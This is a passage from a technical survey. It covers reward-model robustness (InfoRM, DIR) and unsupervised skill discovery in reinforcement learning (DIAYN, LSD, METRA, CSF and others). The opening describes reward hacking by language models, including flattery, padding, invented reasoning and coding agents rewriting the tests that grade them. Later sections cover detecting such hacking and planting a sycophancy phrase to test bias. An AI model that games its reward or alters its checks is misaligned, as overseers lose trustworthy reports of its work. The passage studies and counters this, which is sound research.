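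In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better responses. Later, training pushes the language model towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's data and whose scores are unreliable. The results include padding, flattery and invented reasoning. Agents that write software may also rewrite the tests used to grade them.

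Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attribute much reward hacking to reward models that rely on features irrelevant to human preferences, and they use a bottleneck to filter these out. InfoRM scores a response as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the response.
2. An added layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of up to 128 features, and the encoder draws T from these Gaussians.
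3. A small network converts T into a reward.

For a preferred response with reward r₁ and a rejected one with reward r₂, the loss is

L = log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)) + β (KL₁ + KL₂).

The first term is the standard loss for reward models, and is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one. KL₁ and KL₂ are the penalties on the two representations, measured against a standard Gaussian as before.

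Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation that replaced human annotators with a larger "gold" reward model, which let them measure true quality throughout training. With a standard reward model, the score it assigned kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, especially when they mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

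They then trained 7-billion-parameter language models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table shows how often the model trained with InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties. The KL penalty in the second row is a common safeguard that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their starting values. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

| Alternative to InfoRM | Helpfulness (win / loss, %) | Harmlessness (win / loss, %) | AlpacaFarm instructions (win / loss, %) | Summaries (win / loss, %) |
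|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, although its lead over WARM on AlpacaFarm was negligible.

### Outliers as a sign of hacking

InfoRM's representation can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, such as needless refusals, repetitive text and answers that missed the user's intent. In InfoRM's feature space, most of these were outliers, far from the responses the language model produced before reinforcement learning. In a standard reward model's feature space, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

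The Cluster Separation Index groups the new responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original response, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. Developers can use such a jump as a signal to stop training.

The October 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by Miao, Ding and colleagues, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead:

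D(t) = √[(t − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (t − m)],

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the original responses' representations. This measures distance relative to the natural spread in each direction, so a small shift counts for more in a direction where the original responses hardly vary. The extension uses the distance in two ways. During reinforcement learning, it subtracts γD(t) from the reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. It also measures the severity of hacking by the proportion of responses whose distance would be very unlikely, for example below 1%, if they came from the original distribution.

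Miao and colleagues found the same pattern of outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with the new distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons against InfoRM with the usual KL penalty and lost 13% to 17%. Its advantage was smaller on harmlessness prompts, where it won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%.

The extension also shows a weakness of using the bottleneck alone. For two of the four language models, InfoRM without a penalty lost more often than it won against a standard reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost for all four models.

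The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence that the penalty works than the low number of outliers, because the penalty directly reduces the distance that defines an outlier. Distance also shows only that a response is unusual, so an improvement unlike anything the original model wrote could be counted as hacking.

### Whether a bottleneck removes spurious features

A bottleneck discards information that does not help predict the label, so whether it removes a spurious feature depends on the labels. Suppose that T already records which of two responses is better, Q, and consider also recording which is longer, L. The objective then changes by

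I(Y;L|Q) − β H(L|Q),

where I(Y;L|Q) is what length adds to the prediction of the label once quality is known. If annotators ignore length, this is zero and any positive β favours leaving length out, even if better responses tend to be longer. But suppose that length and quality are independent, and that annotators choose the better response 95% of the time when it is also the longer one and only 60% of the time when it is shorter. Length then adds 0.14 bits about the label at a cost of 1 bit, so recording it improves the objective for any β below 0.14.

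Raising β might not help either, because it first removes the features that contribute least to predicting the label for each bit they use, and length may take fewer bits to record than accuracy. Wang and colleagues call traits such as verbosity, which persist when training reduces complex human values to a single score, "survivor features".

Miao and colleagues argue that annotators care about detail, not length itself. As evidence that InfoRM filters out length, they report that language models trained with it wrote much shorter responses on a dozen datasets than those trained with a standard reward model. The same was true of Llama2-7B in the extension. This suggests that InfoRM rewards length less, but the responses could also be shorter because they contain less of the repetitive text typical of reward hacking. A direct test would compare the scores of responses that differ only in length.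 The simulation with mislabelled pairs does not show whether InfoRM filters out length, because it imitated disagreement among annotators rather than a shared preference.

Benchmark results from the 2025 extension also suggest a limited effect. InfoRM improved accuracy by 0.6 to 6.2 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences in content and aren't swayed by style.

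InfoRM is meant to solve a real problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model trained on data with injected sycophancy had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, slightly below the 49% for random scores.

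In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a bias in the training data to test InfoRM and their own method, DIR. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in 80% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs they added it to the preferred response. They then tested each reward model on clean pairs and on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase.

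| Reward model | Accuracy on clean pairs (%) | Accuracy with the phrase in rejected responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| InfoRM | 86.4 | 84.0 |
| DIR | 87.2 | 86.2 |

The phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.7 points and InfoRM's by 2.4, so the bottleneck weakened the bias but did not remove it. When only 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase, InfoRM's accuracy did not fall. This fits the theory, since a phrase that appears in fewer pairs gives less information about the labels overall. However, differences of a point or two may be noise.

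DIR names the unwanted feature, b, and penalises information about it:

I(label; prompt and responses) − λ I(predicted label; b),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It uses a lower bound for the first term and an approximate upper bound for the second, which depends on a network that guesses b from the reward model's features. Unlike the bottleneck, this penalty applies to b even when b predicts the label, but the designer must know in advance which bias to name.

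Even then, the penalty may only partly succeed. When Li and colleagues named length as the bias, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468. Some correlation may be legitimate if longer responses on that benchmark are often better. But the standard reward model favoured length even though the preferred responses in the training data were about 84 tokens shorter on average than the rejected ones. A designer who checked only the average lengths would have had no reason to name length as a bias.

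## Skill discovery: when distinguishable behaviours are not useful ones

Skill discovery aims to train an agent before anyone has given it a task. The agent practises a set of behaviours, and a designer later selects one, combines several or trains one further. During practice, the reward comes from an estimate of the mutual information between the agent's code z and the states it visits.

### DIAYN's training loop

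Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which later work often uses as a baseline. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw one of N equally likely codes and keep it for the whole episode, which is one run of the simulation.
2. At each time step, give the current state and the code to the policy, the network that chooses actions.
3. Show the resulting state to the discriminator, which outputs a probability q(z|s) for each code.
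4. Give the agent the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where z is the true code and p(z) = 1/N.
5. Update the policy to earn more reward, and the discriminator to guess better.

Suppose there are eight codes. At first the discriminator gives each a probability of 1/8, so every reward is zero. If the robot happens to go left slightly more often under code 3 than under the other codes, the discriminator learns to give code 3 a higher probability when the robot is on the left, perhaps 1/4. Going left under code 3 now earns 1 bit, so the policy does it more often, which makes the code easier to guess. The reward can keep growing until it reaches its maximum of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

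The average of this reward is the Barber–Agakov bound on I(S;Z). DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, the entropy H(A|S,Z) multiplied by 0.1. Eysenbach and colleagues included it because a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. They reasoned that skills that act randomly must visit states that are far apart to remain distinguishable.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC, 2016) is an earlier method that maximises the information between the code and the final state alone, given the starting state. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS) uses the forward form and learns to predict the next state.

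VIC can also learn how often to use each code. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIC soon used only a handful of skills. It sampled the more diverse skills more often, so the others got no training and never improved. DIAYN avoids this by keeping the codes equally likely. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) notes that the original VIC experiments also kept the distribution over codes fixed.

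DIAYN taught HalfCheetah to run in both directions and to flip, and a one-legged hopper to hop, all without any task reward. A second network that chose among the learned skills solved two tasks on which standard methods did poorly: jumping hurdles and visiting five waypoints in order. Training the best skill further also reached good performance sooner than training from scratch.

### Four skills in a 10-by-10 gridworld

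Laskin and colleagues use an example to show how little an agent must do to maximise the objective. An agent starts inside a 10-by-10 grid and has four equally likely codes. If each code sends it to a different neighbouring cell, an observer who sees the cell can always name the code. The mutual information is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the maximum for four codes.

The table compares this solution with two others. S is the agent's cell after it has reached its destination. In the last row, where each skill covers a quarter of the grid evenly, S is a random cell from that quarter.

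| What the four skills do | Cells covered | H(S) (bits) | H(S\|Z) (bits) | I(S;Z) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step to four neighbouring cells | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Go to the four corners | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Roam over one quarter of the grid each | 100 | 6.64 | 4.64 | 2 |

All three score the full 2 bits, so the objective ranks them equally. The forward form includes state entropy, but the extra entropy from roaming appears in both terms and cancels. The values in the table are exact, so a better estimator would not change the ranking.

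DIAYN's bonus for random actions can break a tie between skills that roam and skills that hold still. With four possible moves, acting completely at random has an entropy of 2 bits and earns a bonus of 0.2 bits, so roaming scores higher. Eysenbach and colleagues state that the unique optimum on a gridworld is to divide the cells evenly among the skills, but they prove only that an even division is one optimum without the bonus and close to optimal with it on a large grid. Without the bonus, two skills that push against the top wall from adjacent cells also earn the maximum.

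The bonus is also less effective for a robot because it depends on how random the actions are, regardless of how far they move the robot. A robot can jitter randomly in place and still earn the full discriminator reward if its postures remain distinguishable.

Another way to break the tie is to use more codes. With 100 codes, the agent can reach the maximum of 6.64 bits only if each code has its own cell, so the skills must cover the grid. Laskin and colleagues warn that the agent would then be memorising the environment. This approach also depends on the grid having a limited number of cells, whereas a robot with precise sensors can fit thousands of distinguishable postures into a few degrees of joint movement.

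### Static poses on the Ant robot

Park and colleagues found this failure when they trained DIAYN and DADS on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using continuous codes and the full state. Neither method learned to walk. The robot took up a different posture under each code and stayed roughly where it was. They also measured the average difference between the first and last states of an episode, after rescaling the sensors to comparable units. On Ant and HalfCheetah, both methods produced a smaller difference than a random policy, so training had reduced movement.

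More training made the skills less useful for some tasks. Park and colleagues had a second network choose which of HalfCheetah's skills to use for jumping hurdles. Its scores with DIAYN and DADS skills were lower after 2 million episodes of skill training than after 500,000.

With continuous codes, the reward shows why small movements are enough. If the discriminator is a Gaussian with unit variance, the reward is, apart from a constant,

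−½‖z − μ(s)‖²,

where μ(s) is its best guess of the code. The network μ can multiply a joint angle by any factor. If a knee angle varies by only 0.01 radians, multiplying it by 100 spreads the guesses over a range of 1. The robot can therefore match a wide range of codes by bending its knee very slightly.

The static solution would remain optimal even with a perfect discriminator, so the fault lies in the objective. In the earlier example of a four-legged robot with eight codes, walking and bending a knee tied at 3 bits because an observer could identify the code from either behaviour every time. Walking would score lower if it were less predictable. If an observer could identify its code only 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other seven, the mutual information would fall to 2.25 bits. Similarly, *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* reports that DADS discourages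 HalfCheetah from flipping because its landings are hard to predict.

Designers can get agents to move around by changing the discriminator's input. DADS restricts its model to the robot's horizontal position, and DIAYN's waypoint experiment included a version that used only the centre of mass. The agent then gets a large reward for walking and none for adopting different postures. But the designer has to know in advance that position matters, and the agent has no reason to learn skills such as crouching or jumping on the spot.

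DIAYN learned to hop and run in 2018 but produced frozen poses in later studies. Laskin and colleagues suggest that the simulator had helped in the early experiments. These used OpenAI Gym, where an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. DIAYN's reward subtracts log p(z), so it is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, and the agent gets more reward by staying upright longer. On Gym's hopper, an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step did better at the task than DIAYN. On the DeepMind Control hopper, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, both scored close to zero.

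This comparison covered only the hopper, so it doesn't explain every earlier success. But Laskin and colleagues also saw DIAYN settle into frozen poses on DeepMind Control's two-legged walker and four-legged robot.

### Codes hidden in tiny differences

A robot can also move a great deal and still move in almost the same way under every code. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes how this might happen on a four-legged robot. The agent learns a model that predicts future states, and a discriminator guesses the code from those predictions. If the model can predict the height of a foot very accurately, the policy could lift it 9 cm under one code and 10 cm under another, which is enough to reveal the code but hardly affects the robot's motion.

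The 9 cm and 10 cm figures are hypothetical, but Xie and colleagues also show a trained policy with this problem. The robot seemed to turn clockwise in the same way whatever its code, even though its training included the mutual-information reward. This single example, from an appendix, shows that the failure can occur but not how often it does.

An agent can hide the skill code in a tiny difference in behaviour because of a flaw in the objective itself. A one-centimetre difference that reliably reveals the code adds as much to the true mutual information as a larger one would. A more accurate discriminator makes the problem worse, because a less accurate one might miss the small difference and force the agent to make a larger one.

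The paper's remedy is to add noise to the discriminator's input. Suppose two codes produce states that differ only in the height of one foot, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The best possible discriminator identifies the code 54% of the time if the heights differ by 1 cm, and 98% of the time if they differ by 20 cm. The agent therefore has to make large differences to earn a high reward. In effect, the designer has replaced I(S;Z) with the mutual information between the code and a noisy state, which does depend on the size of a difference. The designer also has to choose how much noise to add to each sensor, which means judging which differences are too small to matter.

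### Why unfamiliar states earn little reward

Skills can also fail to spread because the discriminator has no data about places the agent has never been. Campos and colleagues calculated the rewards for N equally likely codes, assuming perfect knowledge of which codes lead to which visited states. In a state that only one code visits, q(z|s) = 1 and the reward is log N. For an unvisited state, they assumed that the discriminator gives every code the same probability:

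log(1/N) + log N = 0.

With ten codes, the agent receives a reward of 3.32 bits in a familiar state that identifies its code and zero in a new one. The forward form gives the same values. Adding an extra answer for "never seen before" makes the result worse, because the probability of the true code approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit.

Campos and colleagues then trained simplified versions of both forms on a maze of rooms with narrow openings. Most of the ten skills took the agent to different parts of the first room, and training did not extend the area beyond what an untrained, random policy reached. In a long corridor, moving the starting point from the centre towards one end produced completely different skills, although the agent could still reach the same places.

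Real discriminators depart somewhat from the calculation's assumptions. In the maze, the trained discriminator confidently assigned codes to regions the agent had never visited. A new state could therefore yield a high reward, but never more than log N, which a distinguishable skill already receives in the states it visits.

The effect also depends on how much reward the agent gets in familiar states. New states are unattractive mainly once its skills have become easy to tell apart in the familiar ones. In one of DIAYN's tests, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. All the skills overlapped in the hallway and received about zero reward, so the agent lost nothing by leaving. It learned skills that went into the room and separated there.

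Campos and colleagues blame the approximation rather than the objective, pointing out that these methods estimate every distribution from the states the current policy visits. Their proposed method keeps the objective but fixes the distribution of states in advance. They are right that the estimator causes the low reward for new states. If the skills would be easier to tell apart in the next room, going there would raise the true mutual information, but the agent would receive little reward for its first visits. However, once ten skills are perfectly distinguishable in the first room, the true mutual information is already at its maximum of log 10, so even an exact estimator would give the agent no reason to leave.

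Another estimator fault can arise when the same action has different results in the same situation. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows mathematically that this randomness biases the reward in one version of VIC, and in its experiments the bias led to worse training. Correcting it would bring the reward closer to the true mutual information, but would not stop the agent from choosing trivial skills.

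### At most one skill per state

So far the designer has fixed the number of codes. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) considers an algorithm that can use any number of skills, choose how often to use each, and maximise the mutual information exactly.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, every policy is a point in a triangle, and the achievable points form a polygon. If the task reward depends only on the state, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the time shares, so for any such reward, at least one corner of the polygon is optimal. Each corner is also optimal for some reward. With more states, the polygon becomes a polytope, its equivalent in more dimensions.

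Mutual information has a simple meaning in this picture. Let ρ_z be the distribution of states under skill z and ρ̄ the average over all skills. Then

I(S;Z) = E[KL(ρ_z‖ρ̄)].

To maximise the mutual information, the algorithm must use only the policies farthest from the average. These all lie at corners, so every skill it learns is optimal for some task. At the maximum, the skills are also all equally far from the average.

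This last condition limits the number of skills. The average distribution has |S| − 1 free values, where |S| is the number of states, because the shares must add up to 1. The common distance adds one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills are enough to determine all |S| unknowns, and a further skill would fit only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that such coincidences don't occur and conclude that there are at most |S| distinct skills.

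A similar problem is to place a fire station so that the farthest town is as near as possible. The best site is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses all the towns. That circle usually passes through only two or three towns, however many there are. The towns on the circle correspond to the learned skills.

The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, because a deterministic policy chooses one action for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, it could have 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 skills. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore be suboptimal on many tasks. Adding skill codes does not help, because the extra ones duplicate existing skills. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but in one example with three states the skills still covered only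 three of the six corners.

The skills miss these policies because of the objective itself, since the analysis assumes exact values and perfect optimisation. But the theorem only counts the missing policies and does not measure how much reward the agent loses without them. On a given task, one of the learned skills might do nearly as well as a missing policy.

### A starting point for an unknown reward

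The same analysis gives the strongest theoretical argument for skill discovery. Suppose the agent must choose a starting distribution of states, ρ, before it knows the task. An adversary then picks the reward, and the agent adapts to a new distribution, ρ*. Its total cost is

regret + KL(ρ*‖ρ),

where the regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The KL term is the cost of changing its behaviour.

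Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting distribution ρ with the lowest worst-case penalty is ρ̄, the average distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. From any ρ, the agent can always move to the best distribution for the task, ρ⁺, which leaves no regret and incurs a penalty of KL(ρ⁺‖ρ). Against the worst reward, it can do no better. The best starting distribution therefore minimises the largest KL divergence from any achievable distribution to ρ. By a classic result in information theory, that minimum equals the largest possible I(S;Z).

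This explains how an objective that pushes skills apart can produce a good starting point. As the skills move outwards, their average moves towards the policy that was hardest to reach. To use this starting point, the agent picks a skill at random according to the learned probabilities and follows it.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the state, and the starting point is judged by the worst possible reward. For typical tasks, another starting point may be better.
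- The agent can adjust its distribution of states directly. A real agent adjusts network weights and has to explore to find out how the changes affect the states it visits.
- The algorithm finds the exact maximum and can represent every policy. In practice, all the skills share one network.

Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation idealised. Practical methods also tend to start from one selected skill instead of the average over all skills, so the theorem does not predict how well these methods will perform.

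Laskin and colleagues found in a benchmark that the benefit varies. They trained DIAYN for 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on each of 12 tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of an agent that had only the task training.

| Robot (four tasks each) | Without skill training | With DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 628 | 418 |
| Four-legged robot | 254 | 630 |
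| Robotic arm | 100 | 31 |

DIAYN helped on all four tasks with the four-legged robot and hurt on the other eight. The gain was large even though the robot's DIAYN skills looked like frozen poses. Holding a pose may have helped by teaching the robot to stay upright, since its score for standing rose from 392 to 851. On the arm's four tasks, each of which was to reach a different target, starting from the DIAYN skills worked worse than starting from an untrained network.

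## How skill discovery was repaired, and whether mutual information was to blame

Mutual information is the same whether a robot's skills take it across a room or bend one knee by a degree. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 address this by rewarding the distance an agent covers with each skill. Their rewards have the same form, but one measures distance by the difference between sensor readings, another by how rare a movement is, and the third by the time it takes to get from one state to another.

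### LSD and the distance between sensor readings

Park and colleagues developed Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) after finding that earlier methods left the Ant robot in static poses. They started from the usual bound on mutual information. Let φ be a network that turns each state into a vector with as many entries as the code z, and let the discriminator guess the code from Δ, the change in φ between the first and last states of an episode. With a Gaussian discriminator, the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant,

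−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The term Δ·z is large when φ moves far in the direction of the code. The next term penalises long moves, and the last does not depend on the agent's behaviour. The score is highest when Δ equals z, so moving φ any further lowers it.

LSD keeps only Δ·z. On its own, this term could grow without limit, because φ could multiply a tiny movement by a huge factor. LSD therefore adds a constraint for every pair of states x and y:

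‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

A knee movement of 0.01 radians can then change φ by at most 0.01, while walking ten metres can change it by as much as ten. The robot therefore has to change its sensor readings more to get a larger reward.

The total reward splits into one reward per time step, (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, where s′ is the state after s. These rewards add up to Δ·z, so an agent that returns to its starting state earns nothing overall. The designer can also send the agent from s to a goal g without more training, by picking the code that points from φ(s) towards φ(g).

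LSD's weakness is that it treats all sensor readings alike. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested LSD and DIAYN on a simulated robot arm with an object that it could push. Both learned to move the gripper in various ways and ignored the object. LSD counts a metre of gripper movement as much as a metre of object movement, and moving the gripper is much easier.

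### Distances that depend on difficulty

Their own method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), keeps LSD's reward but replaces the distance in the constraint with

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)),

where μ(s) and Σ(s) are the mean and covariance of the next state under the agent's current skills, as estimated by a network. A transition counts as long if the current skills rarely produce it.

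Suppose the gripper's next position typically varies by 1 cm and the object's by 0.1 cm. A gripper movement that ends 3 cm from its expected position has a distance of 9, while an object movement that ends 1 cm from its expected position has a distance of 100. Once the agent has learned to push the object, such movements become common and their distance shrinks, so the reward favours something harder. CSD learned to push the object in different directions without any supervision that singled out the object.

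This d doesn't have to be a valid distance, because Park and colleagues proved that the constraint has the same effect as one using a valid distance that is never larger than d. The sensors' units don't matter, because the covariance rescales them.

### METRA and distance in time

Neither measure suits camera images, where the difference between two sets of pixels is a poor guide to how far apart the situations are. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Reversibly recoding the states changes neither mutual information nor temporal distance, but only temporal distance distinguishes a small movement from a long walk.

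Park and colleagues derived METRA by replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, as in the Wasserstein dependency measure for images. After several simplifications, the objective is to maximise

E[Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of consecutive states.

Constraining consecutive states is enough, because two states that are n time steps apart can then differ by at most n in φ. With codes of length 1, a robot that bends its knee in two time steps can earn a total reward of at most 2, while one that walks away for 200 time steps can earn up to 200. A robot that holds a pose earns nothing more, because φ has stopped changing. Under DIAYN, it would keep earning the maximum reward at every time step as long as the pose revealed its code.

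The number of dimensions in φ also matters. On Ant, φ had only two, so they had to be used for the differences that take longest to produce, such as the robot's position, and could not also record every leg pose. METRA resembles principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. Park and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis with temporal distances.

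The METRA paper compared its method with 11 earlier ones on five simulated robots. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using only 64-by-64-pixel camera images, though a coloured floor helped by letting the agent infer its location. Exploration methods that try to reach every possible state did not fully explore even the surroundings of Ant, another four-legged robot, because the robot could always reach new combinations of joint angles.

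Distance in φ is the same in both directions, even when the temporal distance between two states depends on direction. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 to climb back, the constraint keeps the two states within 1 of each other in φ, so METRA gives little reward for going down. Park and colleagues suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. They also note that METRA only considers skills that move in a straight line in φ, which may limit the variety of skills it learns.

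### The case for mutual information

METRA's success suggested that mutual information was the wrong objective. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Can a MISL Fly?*, where MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. They analysed separately how METRA trains φ and how it trains the agent's policy.

To train φ, METRA does something close to maximising a contrastive bound on mutual information. If the critic is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the bound from the start of this reference becomes

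I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E′[e^((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)]],

where z′ is a random code and E′ averages over such codes. The first term is METRA's objective. If the codes are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the logarithm is approximately ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²/(2d). The second term therefore penalises large changes in φ, much as METRA's constraint limits them. On Ant, with d = 2, Zheng and colleagues measured a slope of 0.23 for this relationship, against a predicted 0.25.

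The argument also assumes that METRA limits only the average squared change in φ. METRA's algorithm adds a weighted term to the objective, min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²), which ε caps at 0.001. Zheng and colleagues ignore ε because it is small, but their formula removes the cap, which is the same as making ε very large. A squared change of 0.5 then cancels out one of 1.5. Under METRA's cap, that takes 500 changes of 0.5, so METRA comes closer to limiting the change between every pair of states.

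Their experiment is more convincing than this derivation. They replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound, left the rest of the method unchanged, and got the same coverage on Ant.

METRA, however, rewards the policy with the first term alone. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration", since it penalises transitions that change φ a lot. LSD had dropped a term with the same effect, −½‖Δ‖², from the Gaussian bound. Zheng and colleagues interpret METRA's shortened reward as a kind of information bottleneck, with a penalty on the information that the change in φ contains about the transition. For continuous states and a φ without noise, that information is usually infinite, so the interpretation really applies to the entropy estimate that they use in its place.

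### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used their analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF):

1. Train φ to maximise the contrastive bound, using the codes of other samples in the batch as negatives.
2. Reward the agent with (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, as METRA does.
3. Train a second network to predict the total future change in φ after each action. Predictions of this kind are called successor features.
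4. Train the policy to choose actions whose predicted change points in the direction of z.

CSF has no explicit constraint, so it doesn't need three of METRA's settings. It adds one setting, a weight on the second term of the bound. Zheng and colleagues set this weight to 5, after finding that values of 2, 5 and 10 gave better coverage than 1. For any given φ, a weight above 1 makes the bound looser, so the agent again did better with a looser bound.

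They tested CSF on six control tasks with ten random seeds each. The results were roughly level with METRA's, with these main exceptions:

| Test | CSF did better | METRA did better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robot arm with a bin | Four-legged robot |
| Reaching a goal without further training | Ant | Four-legged robot, humanoid, kitchen |
| Choosing among skills to do a task | Ant with several goals | Four-legged robot with a goal |

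Both methods were sensitive to the number of dimensions in the code, and the experimenters chose that number separately for each task. Neither method was reliable in a game where the agent had to navigate rooms that changed layout and were only partly visible to it.

### What the ablations support

Zheng and colleagues also tested which parts of CSF mattered by changing them, but only in the Ant environment. When they restored the negative term to the agent's reward, so that the agent maximised the full bound, CSF failed to discover skills.

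A likely reason is that before the agent has learned any skills, its movements have nothing to do with its code, so the first term averages zero. The negative term still applies, and with two-dimensional codes it subtracts about 0.24 nats for a step that changes φ by 1 and nothing for standing still.

The form of the critic mattered just as much. Performance collapsed when φ(s′) − φ(s) was replaced with a network that takes both states together, or with a critic based on a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel. The network that takes both states can represent anything the difference can, so in principle its bound on mutual information is at least as tight. A good bound therefore can't fully explain CSF's success. The difference probably helps because its rewards add up to the net change in φ. A more flexible critic could give a high reward to every step of a movement that goes nowhere, such as waving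 a leg.

These results support using mutual information to train φ, but not as the goal of the agent's behaviour, because the policy no longer maximises plain mutual information and failed when it did. If the contrastive bound approximates METRA's constraint, then CSF, like METRA, limits how much φ can change per step and so rewards the agent for travelling a long way.

The original objection still holds too, because static poses that reveal the code also maximise I(S,S′;Z). Zheng and colleagues showed that a good method does not need the Wasserstein theory, but their method works because it departs from the objective they defend.

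### Separate discriminators and human labels

In several methods from 2026, designers or users supply more of the structure. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, kept the mutual-information reward but changed what the discriminator observes. They trained a four-legged robot with 100 codes and compared three setups that each used a single discriminator with one that used three. In the setup with three, one discriminator observed the robot's velocities, another its tilt and the third its joints, and the agent received the average of their rewards.

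| What the discriminator observes | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9 |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6 |
| Velocities, tilt and joints | 22.2 |
| The same, split among three discriminators | 58.7 |

The single discriminator with all the observations produced the fastest rise in reward and the worst coverage. Most of its skills were stationary poses. When the observations are split between discriminators, a robot whose poses are recognisable only from its joints gets a third of the maximum reward, so it also has to vary its velocity and tilt to earn the rest. The coverage measure favours the split somewhat, because it includes velocities and tilt but not joint positions. The designer also has to decide how to divide the observations.

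Wide coverage can itself be undesirable if some places are dangerous. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, scored skills on Ant by adding 1 for each safe square visited and subtracting 1 for each unsafe one:

| Task | DIAYN | METRA | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | −4 | −1,426 | 1,333 |
| Stay within a set range | 4 | −1,247 | 362 |
| Avoid holes | 4 | 1,179 | 1,149 |

DIAYN avoided danger by hardly moving, while METRA spread into both safe and unsafe areas. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by a weight between 0 and 2, which depends on the current state's distance in φ from states labelled bad, neutral or good. If the nearest bad state is 1 away, the nearest neutral one 3 and the nearest good one 5, the weight is about 0.15, so the agent gets little reward for going further.

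The method needed only 40 labelled clips of 20 states for most tasks, but a program that knew the rules, rather than a person, supplied the labels. The method assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable. This assumption is weakest at the edge of a hazard, where a single step can lead from safety into danger. Counting steps is still often more reliable than comparing sensor readings, which can be similar for a standing robot and a fallen one. When Luan and colleagues used distances between raw states instead, the score for staying in the north fell to 658.

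### Self-play, and what mutual information adds

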